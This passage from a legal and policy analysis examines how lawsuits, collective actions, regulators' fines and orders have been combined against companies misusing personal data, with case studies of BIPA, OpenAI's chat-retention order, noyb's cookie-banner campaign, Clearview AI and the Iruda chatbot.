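- The company itself cited public concern and the lack of clear rules.

The lawsuit probably contributed, since it had made the feature expensive, but it can't explain a global closure alone. In October 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. Reuters reported at the time that the trial would leave out Illinois and Texas, the two American states where Meta had paid the most, along with Britain, the EU and South Korea. That pattern fits deterrence better than a general change of mind about face recognition. However, the new tests have a different purpose from Tag Suggestions, and Meta has since extended them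 to Britain and the EU.

### What the fall in BIPA filings shows

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company violates BIPA every time it scans someone without the required consent. An employee who clocks in with a fingerprint four times a day for 250 days would have 1,000 claims, worth $1 million at the lower rate. The defendant in the case, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe $17 billion.

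Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. A claim by an employee who was scanned repeatedly is now worth $1,000. New BIPA lawsuits then fell 65%, from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025.

This is good evidence that the size of statutory damages affects how many cases lawyers bring, but very little evidence about whether companies scan fewer people unlawfully. Filings could also have fallen because years of litigation had taught employers to get consent, or because the amendment made consent easier to get by accepting electronic signatures. Some lawyers may have started suing under other privacy laws instead. The number of filings is also a poor measure of unlawful scanning, since one suit may concern fifty workers and another seven million users.

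To learn whether companies changed their conduct, researchers would have to check a sample of them for written releases and retention schedules before and after the amendment, and compare them with companies in a state whose law did not change. If compliance got worse in Illinois after 2024, that would suggest the earlier, larger damages had encouraged companies to comply.

### Do class actions deter companies?

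In *The Conservative Case for Class Actions* (2019), Vanderbilt law professor Brian Fitzpatrick reviewed the research and concluded that class actions deter misconduct. Much of that research concerns shareholder suits over misleading accounts. Companies publish accounts every quarter, so researchers can see whether a firm's rivals become more careful after it is sued. AI developers publish no such record of their training data, and the finding may not apply to them.

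The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, has argued that class actions do little for the people they are meant to help. In a 2013 study for the Chamber, the law firm Mayer Brown followed 148 consumer and employee class actions filed in 2009. None had ended in a judgment for the class on the merits. The firm found payment figures for only six settlements, and in five of them at most 12% of the class received anything.

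Both sides have a stake in the debate. Plaintiffs' lawyers have often paid Fitzpatrick to serve as an expert witness in support of their fee requests. The Chamber's members are the companies that get sued, and Mayer Brown defends such companies. Six settlements are also too few to support conclusions about class actions in general.

The two findings are compatible. Deterrence depends on how much the company pays, regardless of who receives it, so a settlement in which most people never file a claim could still change the company's behaviour. But if unclaimed money returns to the company, a low claims rate reduces what it pays. In *Bartz*, none of the fund goes back to Anthropic. The claims rate was also exceptionally high. Writer Beware cites estimates that fewer than 10% of class members usually take part, and few consumer cases offer $3,000 a claim or have publishers and writers' groups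 to spread the word.

Anthropic raised a more serious objection when it opposed certification. If companies settle because a trial is too risky, they may pay whether or not they broke the law. Such a penalty gives them a reason to avoid being sued, for example by keeping quiet about their data, but little reason to obey the law. The objection is weak in *Bartz*, where the judge had already ruled that the pirated library was not fair use. It would be stronger if a developer settled before any court had ruled on which practices were unlawful.

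### Users' privacy suits against OpenAI

Recent suits by ChatGPT users show how much harder privacy claims are to win. In one, a woman says that OpenAI disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case on the grounds that she had accepted terms that mention sharing prompts with third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). In another, filed that September, two users say that employees of outside companies read millions of chats without users' consent, Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports.

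These are allegations, and OpenAI's defence in the first case is that users consented by accepting the terms of use. If that counts as consent, developers can protect themselves by disclosing a practice in their terms, and a successful defence would encourage others to do so instead of changing how they handle data. If it doesn't, the value of a claim will depend on whether the plaintiffs can find a law that sets fixed damages. Many privacy plaintiffs use California's wiretapping law because it allows $5,000 per violation.

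### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

A lawsuit can also make a developer hold more personal data. American litigants must keep anything that could be evidence, and in the New York copyright case this duty conflicted with OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. The news publishers wanted the chats as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced articles. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

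The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand a "sweeping and unnecessary" overreach. OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, since the logs could help the other side, but the order also meant that someone who deleted a conversation about an illness or a divorce that summer could no longer rely on the company to erase it. OpenAI said that it stored the chats separately, that only a small legal and security team could see them, and that the order did not change which chats it trained on.

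The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve chats on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named. In October 2025 it was still holding users' data from April to September.

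In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and of hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Developers can therefore face sanctions motions for deleting chats as well as privacy complaints for keeping them.

Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies, recommends proposing a narrower plan early in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. Sampling is one option. The publishers needed a large random selection of chats to estimate how often ChatGPT repeats newspaper articles, not every conversation users had tried to delete. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

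## Collective actions by European consumer and privacy organisations

Unlike users in the United States, ChatGPT users in Europe usually can't start a class action themselves. They need an approved organisation to bring a representative action for them. A 2020 EU directive requires every member state to offer at least one procedure for such actions. It covers breaches of the GDPR and many other laws, including the AI Act, which the EU added later. By June 2026, Spain was the only member state that had not fully adopted the rules.

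### How a representative action works

The directive calls an approved organisation a "qualified entity". *Explaining collective redress* (Rijo, 2026) lists six conditions it must meet to sue in another EU country. It must be a legal person, be non-profit, be solvent, have done twelve months of public consumer work, be independent of businesses and funders with a stake in the outcome, and publish its sources of funding. The EU had 88 qualified entities in October 2026, according to *Explaining qualified entity* (Rijo, 2026).

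A qualified entity can get an injunction without proving that anyone suffered a loss, which helps when the loss from a developer training on people's data can't be measured. Compensation does depend on harm, and the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) says courts should avoid punitive damages, so the amount reflects users' harm rather than the developer's gain.

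Most countries make people opt in to a claim for compensation, while the Netherlands and Portugal include them unless they opt out. People who live outside the country where the court sits must always opt in, so no organisation can bring a single opt-out claim for all of a developer's European users.

The loser normally pays the winner's costs, so an organisation that sues Meta or Google risks a very large bill. The European Commission explains that governments have to help, for example with public funding, lower court fees or legal aid. In practice, many organisations turn to litigation funders, investors that pay for a case in return for a share of the proceeds. A court can reject a funder that might steer the case away from consumers' interests.

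A 1634 statute forbids third-party litigation funding in Ireland. *Ireland has had one Big Tech class action in five years* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites this ban to explain why organisations have filed only one collective action there, even though most large technology companies have their European headquarters in the country. The five years run from the adoption of the EU's Representative Actions Directive, but its rules have applied only since June 2023. An Irish headquarters also does not rule out a claim elsewhere, and a Dutch foundation has sued X in Amsterdam.

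### The Dutch and British systems

Since January 2020, Dutch law has let a foundation claim damages for all residents of the Netherlands who don't opt out. The Foundation for Market Information Research, known as SOMI, brought a claim against X under this law in August 2024. The claim concerns data breaches, hate speech and targeted advertising, not AI training.

X questioned SOMI's finances and its funders' influence. SOMI (2026) reports that the court asked for more evidence on both in May 2026, and in October accepted that SOMI had enough money and kept control of the claim. The court also made SOMI the exclusive representative of the three groups of users concerned. Reaching this stage took 26 months, and the court has not yet considered whether X broke the law.

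The United Kingdom has left the EU, and its courts have blocked most opt-out claims over data. In *Lloyd v Google*, the consumer campaigner Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked them in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for each user for loss of control of their data alone, which would have meant the court didn't have to examine each case. The Supreme Court rejected this approach in November 2021. It held that the statute then in force allowed compensation only for material damage or distress, and that a court would have to assess what had happened to each person.

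The claimant in *Prismall v Google* relied on a different legal basis, misuse of private information, under which loss of control can count as harm. He represented about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had passed to DeepMind, Google's AI company, for an app that warned doctors of kidney problems. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024 because a claim on behalf of all the patients had to succeed even for the one with the weakest case, and some patients' information was too trivial or already too widely known.

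Claimants can use competition law to avoid these rulings. Since 2015 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal has been able to approve opt-out claims, but only for breaches of competition law. One such claim, on behalf of 46 million Facebook users, seeks payment for Meta's use of their data. According to Law360's *Meta Tries To Trim Facebook Users' UK Class Action*, Meta has told the Court of Appeal that such payments aren't available in competition cases. Even if the users win, such claims will mostly threaten companies with a dominant position in their market, and many AI developers don't have one.

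### What counts as harm

Under the GDPR, people can claim for non-material damage, meaning harm other than financial loss. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, but that the harm doesn't have to be serious. Heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that the court has since accepted that worry or anger can qualify if the claimant proves it. In March 2026 the court added that damage includes, in principle, losing control of one's data or not knowing whether a company has used it. SCC Online (2026) notes that claimants still have to show they actually suffered this harm.

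Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 18 November 2024 that even a brief loss of control over personal data is damage in itself, whether or not anyone misuses the data, according to Baker Tilly's *Non-material damages* (2024). In that case, strangers had used Facebook's friend search to match phone numbers to accounts, and data on more than 500 million users appeared online in 2021. The court considered about €100 appropriate compensation. The claimant also succeeded in seeking an injunction against certain uses of the data and a declaration on compensation for future harm, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). The court repeated its position on loss of control a year later, in a case about a music streaming service whose users' data had reached the darknet (Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026)).

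This matters for collective actions because people react differently to the same breach, and a court can't find out how each person reacted without asking them. Loss of control can be the same for everyone whose data a company used in the same way, so an organisation can try to prove it once for the whole group, although a similar argument failed in *Lloyd*.

But it may not help much against web scraping. In March 2026 a German appeal court ruled that people don't lose control of data that was already public (Freshfields, 2026). That case was about unwanted marketing, but a developer that trained on public posts would surely cite it. Users whose private chats ended up in a training set would have a stronger claim. The case law is still unsettled, and Allnutt and Becker (2026), in *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU*, say the latest decisions add to its complexity.

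### What €100 each adds up to

Suppose a developer trains a model on the private chats of 1 million people without a legal basis, and a court awards €100 to each person in the claim.

| System | People in the claim | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, and nobody leaves | 1,000,000 | €100 million |
| Opt-in, and 2% join | 20,000 | €2 million |

If the breach earned the developer €50 million, as in the earlier examples, the opt-out claim would outweigh the gain as long as the developer thought it was more likely than not to have to pay. The opt-in claim could never outweigh it, because each of the 20,000 people would have to receive €2,500 for the total to match the gain. A funder would probably not take the opt-in case, since 30% of €2 million is €600,000, which may not cover the legal fees.

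The Facebook case has a similar gap between potential and actual claims. Taylor Wessing (2025) calculates that Meta would owe €600 million if all 6 million affected users in Germany claimed €100 each. *Facebook Users Affected by Data Breach Eligible for Compensation* (Insurance Journal, 2024) reports that thousands were claiming when the court ruled. At that rate, ten thousand successful claims would cost Meta €1 million plus legal fees.

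### noyb's warnings about cookie banners

The clearest measured effect of organised action in Europe comes from complaints to regulators rather than a lawsuit. On 31 May 2021 the privacy group noyb sent draft complaints to the operators of 516 websites that used cookie banners from the software supplier OneTrust. If an operator didn't fix its banner by a set deadline, noyb would send the complaint to a data protection authority.

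According to noyb (2021), the companies had fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days. Dimova and colleagues overstate this as 42% of the websites. Only 18% of the companies complied fully, and noyb filed complaints against the other 422.

| Violation | Share of companies that fixed it |
|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | 68% |
| Misleading button colours | 46% |
| No reject button | 42% |
| Claiming a legitimate interest in tracking without consent | 22% |
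| No easy way to withdraw consent | 18% |

In Dimova and colleagues' data, the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. This rise can't all be attributed to noyb's campaign, because France fined Google and Meta over their banners midway through this period, and reject buttons also became more common on sites that didn't use OneTrust. The 42% figure is better evidence of the campaign's effect because it covers only 30 days and predates the French fines, though noyb had no comparison group for that month.

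In October 2022 noyb rescanned 1,631 OneTrust sites that had all had violations in March 2021, comparing the 483 it had warned with the 1,148 it had never contacted. According to noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022), 56% of all the sites had improved, including 543 (47%) of those it had never contacted. These figures imply that about 77% of the warned sites had improved.

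The gap of 30 percentage points is only a rough estimate of a letter's effect. noyb sent its warnings to the most visited sites, which may have had more staff to fix a banner. But many owners who received no letter had heard about the campaign, so the comparison may understate the campaign's total effect.

OneTrust's role is disputed. noyb's *Final round of “One Trust” cookie banners* reports that the company alerted its customers and made its default settings more compliant. Rege (2022), in *August Cookie Complaints From Noyb*, offered customers a guide to configuring their banners. Dimova and colleagues nevertheless credit the website owners, because noyb had written to the owners directly. If the new defaults caused much of the change, they were still a response to the campaign, but the lesson would be to put pressure on suppliers such as OneTrust.

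### Why a deadline can work better than a distant fine

A website owner who ignored noyb's letter could expect a complaint within weeks. A fine might follow years later or not at all. The complaint was a small consequence, but it was nearly certain and easy to avoid. noyb's *More Cookie Banners to go* (2022) explains that the later letters included step-by-step instructions for changing the software settings and gave owners 60 days to do so. Owners who followed the instructions heard no more about it.

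The threat seems to have weakened over time. noyb sent about 270 more letters in March 2022, and this time the companies fixed only 24% of the violations, although they had twice as long. noyb called the remaining companies "hopeless cases". They may also have noticed that no authority had yet decided any of the complaints from 2021, and a private group's deadline works only while companies believe that someone with the power to punish them will eventually act.

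noyb separately approached 36 major websites, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Twitter, and all refused to change their cookie banners. Adding a reject button costs little, but it reduces revenue for a business that depends on tracking. According to industry figures that noyb cites, manipulative banners get more than 90% of visitors to accept, though only 3% want to.

AI developers have even more reason to resist, because training data is central to their product. noyb also couldn't scan their training pipelines for violations the way it scanned thousands of cookie banners.

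Warning letters did not stop Meta from training AI on Europeans' posts. A German consumer association sent one on 30 April 2025, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*, and noyb sent another two weeks later, but Meta began training on 27 May. Organised complaints may have had more effect a year earlier. On 6 June 2024 noyb asked authorities in 11 countries to stop the same plan, and Meta paused it eight days later at the Irish regulator's request. But Meta had told that regulator about its plans in March, so it might have paused without noyb's complaints.

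### Collective actions against AI developers

By early December 2026, no European collective action was known to have won an injunction or compensation over the use of personal data in AI training. GEMA's victories over OpenAI and Suno in Munich concerned songwriters' copyright. The table also includes cases about other uses of data by AI developers and companies closely tied to them.

| Action | Aim | Result so far |
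|---|---|---|
| Consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia v Meta, Cologne, May 2025 | Stop AI training on users' posts | Court refused |
| noyb's warning letter to Meta, May 2025 | Stop the same training, with a possible class action to follow | Meta went ahead; no report of a suit |
| SOMI v Meta, Schleswig-Holstein, June 2025 | Stop the training after it had begun | Court dismissed the application in August 2025 |
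| SOMI v X, Amsterdam, August 2024 | Compensation over data breaches and ad targeting, among other things | Court let the case proceed in October 2026 |
| Facebook users v Meta, United Kingdom | Payment for data use, under competition law | Dispute over the scope of the claim at the Court of Appeal |
| noyb's complaints against Scale AI, October 2026 | Regulatory action over alleged surveillance of workers on its AI training platform, Outlier | No decision reported |

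The court rejected SOMI's emergency application because it saw no urgency (Digital Policy Alert, *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie*). Meta had announced its training plan in April, but SOMI did not apply until 27 June, a month after training started. An organisation that wants an emergency order has to be ready to sue as soon as a developer reveals its plans.

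Acting early is also risky, because the organisation must then argue a technical case within days. In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025) criticises the Cologne judges for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before. Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them on the claimant's side.

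A defeat in court can also discourage others from acting. Pesch reports that Hamburg's data protection authority told the Cologne court it would start its own urgent proceedings against Meta, but dropped the idea after the judgment to keep the European position consistent.

More claims for money are coming, though not yet against AI developers. noyb started its first collective redress project in 2025 (noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!*). In 2026 it sent a formal warning to the German credit agency SCHUFA, announced an injunction and opened a list for people interested in a class action, according to noyb's *‘Shadow database’ scandal*. Credit agencies are easier to sue than AI developers because they hold a separate file on each person and can be made to disclose it.

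### Funders, delays and small payments

Businesses object that collective actions enrich investors. They can point to *Merricks v Mastercard*, a British case about card fees that covered some 44 million adults. Its lawyers had valued the claim at about £14 billion, but it settled for £200 million. Rijo reports that the funder recovered at least £41 million in costs and made a profit of about £22.5 million, so it received almost a third of the settlement. Consumers got a pot of £100 million.

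The funder, Innsworth, had opposed the settlement because it thought the sum was too low. An investor seeking a bigger return may push for a bigger penalty, which helps deterrence, but it may also prolong a case that consumers would rather end. Courts can supervise this conflict, as the Dutch judges did when they required SOMI to show that it controlled its own claim. Banning outside funding removes the conflict, but Ireland's experience suggests that it also prevents most cases from being brought.

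The delays are harder to defend. In October 2026, 408 of noyb's 890 cases were still pending. Complaints can have an effect before anyone decides them, and noyb withdrew three of its cookie complaints because the companies had already fully complied. But SOMI needed 26 months just to get its case against X admitted, and a developer can train several generations of models in that time.

Individual payments are usually small. In *Merricks*, each claimant could expect at least £45 only because about 5% of those eligible were likely to claim. Supporters of collective actions argue that the total deters a company, and that €100 for a lost phone number is fair if nothing worse happened. The deterrence argument holds for opt-out claims. Under opt-in, which most EU countries chose, few people will sign up for €100, so the total stays small. In those countries, an organisation suing a large AI developer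 has more to gain from an injunction, which can protect every user without requiring them to join.

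## Combining instruments and checking that they are obeyed

Regulators and claimants rarely plan their actions together. Each uses the powers it has, so a company can face a fine in one country, an injunction in a second and a class action in a third, all over the same data. The face-search company Clearview AI has faced nearly every instrument since 2020, so it is a good case for comparing the instruments.

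### What each action changed at Clearview

A Clearview customer uploads a photo of a stranger and gets back other photos of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. The lawsuits began after *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020.

| When | Action | What Clearview changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First US class actions | Said in a May 2020 court filing that it was dropping all private customers |
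| May 2022 | Settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group | Accepted a permanent US ban on most private sales and let Illinois residents opt out |
| 2022 to 2024 | Fines and deletion orders in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands, and an erasure order in Austria | No known change |
| March 2025 | A US judge approved a class settlement worth a 23% stake in the company | Began setting revenue aside; an appeals court cancelled the approval in July 2026 |
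| October 2025 | A UK tribunal ruled that the British regulator could act against it | No known change; Clearview appealed |
| October 2025 | noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria | No known change |

France, Greece and Italy each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France had also ordered it to delete data about people in the country. Clearview sent no proof that it had done so, and the French authority fined it another €5.2 million in April 2023, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. These penalties total €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) reported that Clearview had paid none of them and appeared not to have deleted Europeans' data.

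Clearview's database kept growing. The company claimed more than 10 billion faceprints in May 2022 and more than 60 billion photos by October 2025. It has a commercial reason to overstate these figures, but they don't suggest that the European orders slowed its collection.

Clearview says the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It has also said that it can't delete French residents' data because a photo doesn't reveal someone's citizenship. That is a weak excuse, since the GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship. Clearview also agreed in the ACLU settlement to keep trying to filter out photos taken in or uploaded from Illinois, and it could try the same with France. The filter would miss many photos but would still catch some.

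### Why American orders worked better than European fines

EU authorities can't seize assets in the United States, and no treaty requires American courts to collect their fines. They have also had trouble delivering their decisions. Greece sent its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from Clearview came to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company and did not expect payment. Italy's authority sought the FTC's help in formally notifying Clearview, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. The FTC's help might solve the delivery problem, but it would not oblige anyone to collect the fine.

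An American court can punish Clearview for contempt if it disobeys an order, and has power over its bank accounts, offices and staff. Its customers are also in the United States. The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* lists what the company accepted in 2022. Besides the ban on most private sales, it agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, and to stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. It also had to spend $50,000 advertising the opt-out.

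But the settlement required less of Clearview than the European orders did. The company had said it was dropping private customers three weeks before the ACLU sued, so that lawsuit can't have caused the change. The earlier class actions and the bad publicity are more likely causes. By 2022 its chief executive was planning to concentrate on federal agencies, according to The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access*. The settlement was valuable because it made a voluntary withdrawal from the private market permanent, but Clearview could still scrape photos and sell searches to governments outside Illinois. The European orders would have shrunk its database. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview argued at a UK hearing in October 2026 that having to delete data could end its business.

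The comparison therefore exaggerates the power of American courts. Clearview obeyed an order that let it stay in business, and nobody knows how it would have responded to an American order to delete everything.

### A settlement paid in shares

The class action against Clearview ended in an unusual settlement because the company could not pay a large sum. The mediator thought the victims might recover only a small fraction of their damages even if they won at trial. The two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company was sold or listed its shares. The court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview was valued at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $52 million.

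Objectors said this tied the victims' compensation to the growth of the business they had sued over. A group of states also objected that the deal did nothing to stop Clearview from using people's data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected both criticisms in July 2026 but cancelled the settlement's approval because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would receive the least. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re Clearview AI* that the split might be reasonable, but that the court could not tell without separate representation. The parties now have to renegotiate or go to trial, more than six years after the first suits.

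Giving victims a stake in Clearview avoids bankrupting the company, but it is a poor way to change its conduct, because the victims and their lawyers earn more if Clearview sells more searches. If a company can pay only in shares, the settlement should also limit what it does with the data. Clearview would probably have refused such limits, as the court acknowledged, so the only alternative to shares may have been a trial that used up the company's money.

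### The British appeal and the Austrian complaint

Clearview ignored the EU authorities but appealed in Britain, where the regulator had fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power over the company. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025. It found that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour and that selling to foreign police forces did not exempt the company.

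The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge over three days in October 2026. One issue is whether the company escapes British law because its customers are foreign governments (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had appeared by early December. Even if the regulator wins, a tribunal still has to decide whether Clearview broke the law, and the regulator would then have to collect the fine from an American company. A win would still help in other cases, because it would settle that a foreign developer can come under UK law by scraping Britons' photos for a service like Clearview's.

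Austrian law makes some data protection breaches a crime, and noyb asked prosecutors in October 2025 to act against Clearview and its managers. Prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures that data protection authorities lack, and a manager under investigation might have to stop travelling to Europe. No charges were known by early December 2026, so this use of criminal law remains untested.

### Iruda, a chatbot trained on private messages

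In the Iruda case, South Korean authorities were dealing with a domestic company they could easily reach. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, launched Iruda in December 2020 as a chatbot with the personality of a female student. It had built Iruda from KakaoTalk messages that about 600,000 people had uploaded to its other apps, including one that analysed couples' conversations. The company withdrew Iruda within about three weeks, after the chatbot made hateful remarks and users complained about their privacy.

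South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000, in April 2021. It held that mentioning "new services" in the privacy policy was not enough to establish consent to build a chatbot. About 250 users also sued, and in June 2025 a Seoul court awarded successful claimants between 100,000 and 400,000 won each. Even if all 250 had received the maximum, the total would have been about 100 million won, roughly the same as the fine.

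Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in 2022, saying that it had removed identifying details from the training conversations and that the new chatbot no longer answered with sentences real people had written. Few of the larger cases led to such changes in the training pipeline. Neither penalty was big enough to explain the changes. The public reaction had already forced the company to take Iruda down, and it needed users to trust the next version. The regulator probably helped by explaining what the company had done wrong. The lawsuit gave some users money, but the court's decision came nearly three years after the relaunch.

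### Two theories of combination

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of escalating sanctions and arranges them in a pyramid. At the bottom, the regulator uses persuasion, which is how it handles most cases. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines, criminal penalties and finally the loss of the right to operate. It moves back down if the company starts to cooperate. Persuasion works because the regulator can impose a severe sanction, even if it almost never does.

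This fits several AI cases. Companies promised Ireland's regulator that they would not train on private messages, because it could have taken them to court if they refused. noyb's letters to websites using OneTrust banners became less effective after no authority punished the websites that ignored the first batch. European authorities escalated their enforcement against Clearview and found that they had no usable sanction at the top of the pyramid.

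The theory works less well for a breach that is already over. If regulators always start with a warning, a company's first breach goes unpunished, and a developer may need only one unlawful training run to build a valuable model. The regulator also has to notice when a company stops cooperating. It can see a missing reject button the same day but may not learn for years what went into a training set. Persuasion therefore suits planned or minor breaches better than a large one from which the developer has already benefited.

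In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell examined when society should rely on lawsuits after harm and when on rules set in advance. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than regulators about their risks, and they save the cost of supervising companies that harm no one. Rules work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

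An AI developer knows far more about its training data than any regulator, which favours liability. But the harm is often spread over millions of people who may never learn that a company used their data, and a company like Clearview could not pay them anyway, which favours regulation. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both in such mixed situations. Rules set a minimum, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to do more when they know of a risk that the regulator missed. So meeting the regulator's standard should not automatically protect a company from being sued.

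The corporate crime review by Schell-Busey and colleagues also supports combining measures, although it did not test these particular combinations on AI developers.

### How one action helps or weakens another

When a regulator finds a breach, private claimants can save years of work. Under the EU directive on representative actions, a final decision by a court or authority in any member state can serve as evidence in another claim against the same company for the same practice. The decision doesn't automatically prove the case, but an organisation with a small budget no longer has to investigate the breach from the beginning.

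According to noyb, Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions against it. An approved organisation could use those decisions to seek damages in Europe and then ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Many US states' laws on enforcing foreign judgments exclude fines but can cover compensation. Clearview would argue that the European court had no power over a company without a presence in Europe, and it might win. But a damages judgment would have a better chance of being enforced than a fine, and nobody seems to have tried this.

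Claimants who wait for a regulator's decision before suing also take a risk. If a court annuls the decision, as the Rome court did with the OpenAI fine, they lose their best evidence, and the deadline for suing may have passed by then. The FTC usually settles without the company admitting anything, so its cases help later claimants less than a contested decision would.

One claim can also weaken another. The ACLU had already obtained a ban on private sales when the Clearview class action reached settlement talks, so the class had less to gain from an injunction and its lawyers concentrated on money. This division of labour was sensible, but it meant that nobody was seeking limits on the government searches that make up Clearview's remaining business.

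### When penalties overlap

In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The jury had found 43.9 million violations, and the judge reduced the total from $219.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case* (2026). The reduction lowered the amount per violation from $5,000 to about $570.

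New Mexico's $25 billion judgment against Meta is worth almost $12,000 for each of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents. If every state won as much per resident, Meta would owe about $4 trillion, roughly twenty times its 2025 revenue. Meta had already paid the FTC $5 billion to settle a case prompted by the same scandal. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that the judge based the award on lies Meta told the public about its privacy practices, some of them after the scandal, so the two cases did not punish exactly the same conduct. An appeal may still reduce the award.

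Penalties can be excessive in total even when each is reasonable on its own. In the earlier example, €10 million of harm and a one-in-five chance of punishment called for a €50 million fine. If victims also recover €10 million whenever the company is fined, its expected cost is one-fifth of €60 million, or €12 million, which is more than the harm. Reducing the fine to €40 million would bring the expected cost back to €10 million.

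Excessive penalties do more harm when the law is unclear. Little is lost if they scare a company away from training on stolen medical records. But if the law is uncertain, developers may also avoid data they are entitled to use, or refuse to offer a product in a country with several active enforcers. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out what the law allows, so excessive penalties may hurt smaller rivals most.

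The simplest protection against excessive combined penalties is for each authority or court to subtract what the company has already paid for the same conduct, where the penalties' purposes overlap. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that two authorities may punish the same conduct only if the law provides for it, they coordinate, and the total fits the seriousness of the breach. But authorities and courts should not subtract unpaid fines. Otherwise, Clearview's European fines would reduce its penalties everywhere else even though it has not paid them.

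### Choosing a mix

1. Find out whether the breach is still happening. If it is, stop it before arguing about money.
2. List what the company would keep after it stops, such as the data, a model, its profits or a lead over its rivals.
3. Find something it values that an authority or court can reach, such as bank accounts, customers, a place in an app store or its managers' freedom to travel.
4. Choose the cheapest instrument for each thing the company would keep, and check whether any two punish it for the same thing.
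5. Decide how to test compliance before making the order, while the company still has something to gain by agreeing.

| Type of breach | Start with | Then add | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent and continuing, such as training on private messages | A temporary stop order, or a commitment backed by the threat of one | Conditions the company must meet before it restarts, and a fine for the period before the stop | The company rewrites its notices and leaves the data in the model |
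| Past and profitable, such as a finished model built on unlawful data | Deletion or retraining if the data supplied most of the model's value, otherwise a fine larger than the gain | Damages claims that use the regulator's finding | Appeals last longer than the model is useful |
| Small harm to many people | An opt-out claim or one for statutory damages, where the law allows it | An injunction, which protects people who never join | Few people sign up, or the payment leaves the practice untouched |
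| Company abroad | An authority or court where it has assets or customers | Action against local customers and app stores, and cases against managers | Authorities impose fines that they can't collect |

When regulators can't enforce penalties against a company, its customers are often the easiest target. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and its Dutch counterpart has warned organisations that they could face penalties if they use it. Such actions can stop the company from selling in a country, but they can't stop it from scraping photos of the people who live there.

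One authority will rarely have every power in a row of the table. It can still share its evidence with another authority, publish enough detail for claimants to rely on, and time its decision so that claimants can sue before their deadline.

### Fourteen years of supervising Facebook

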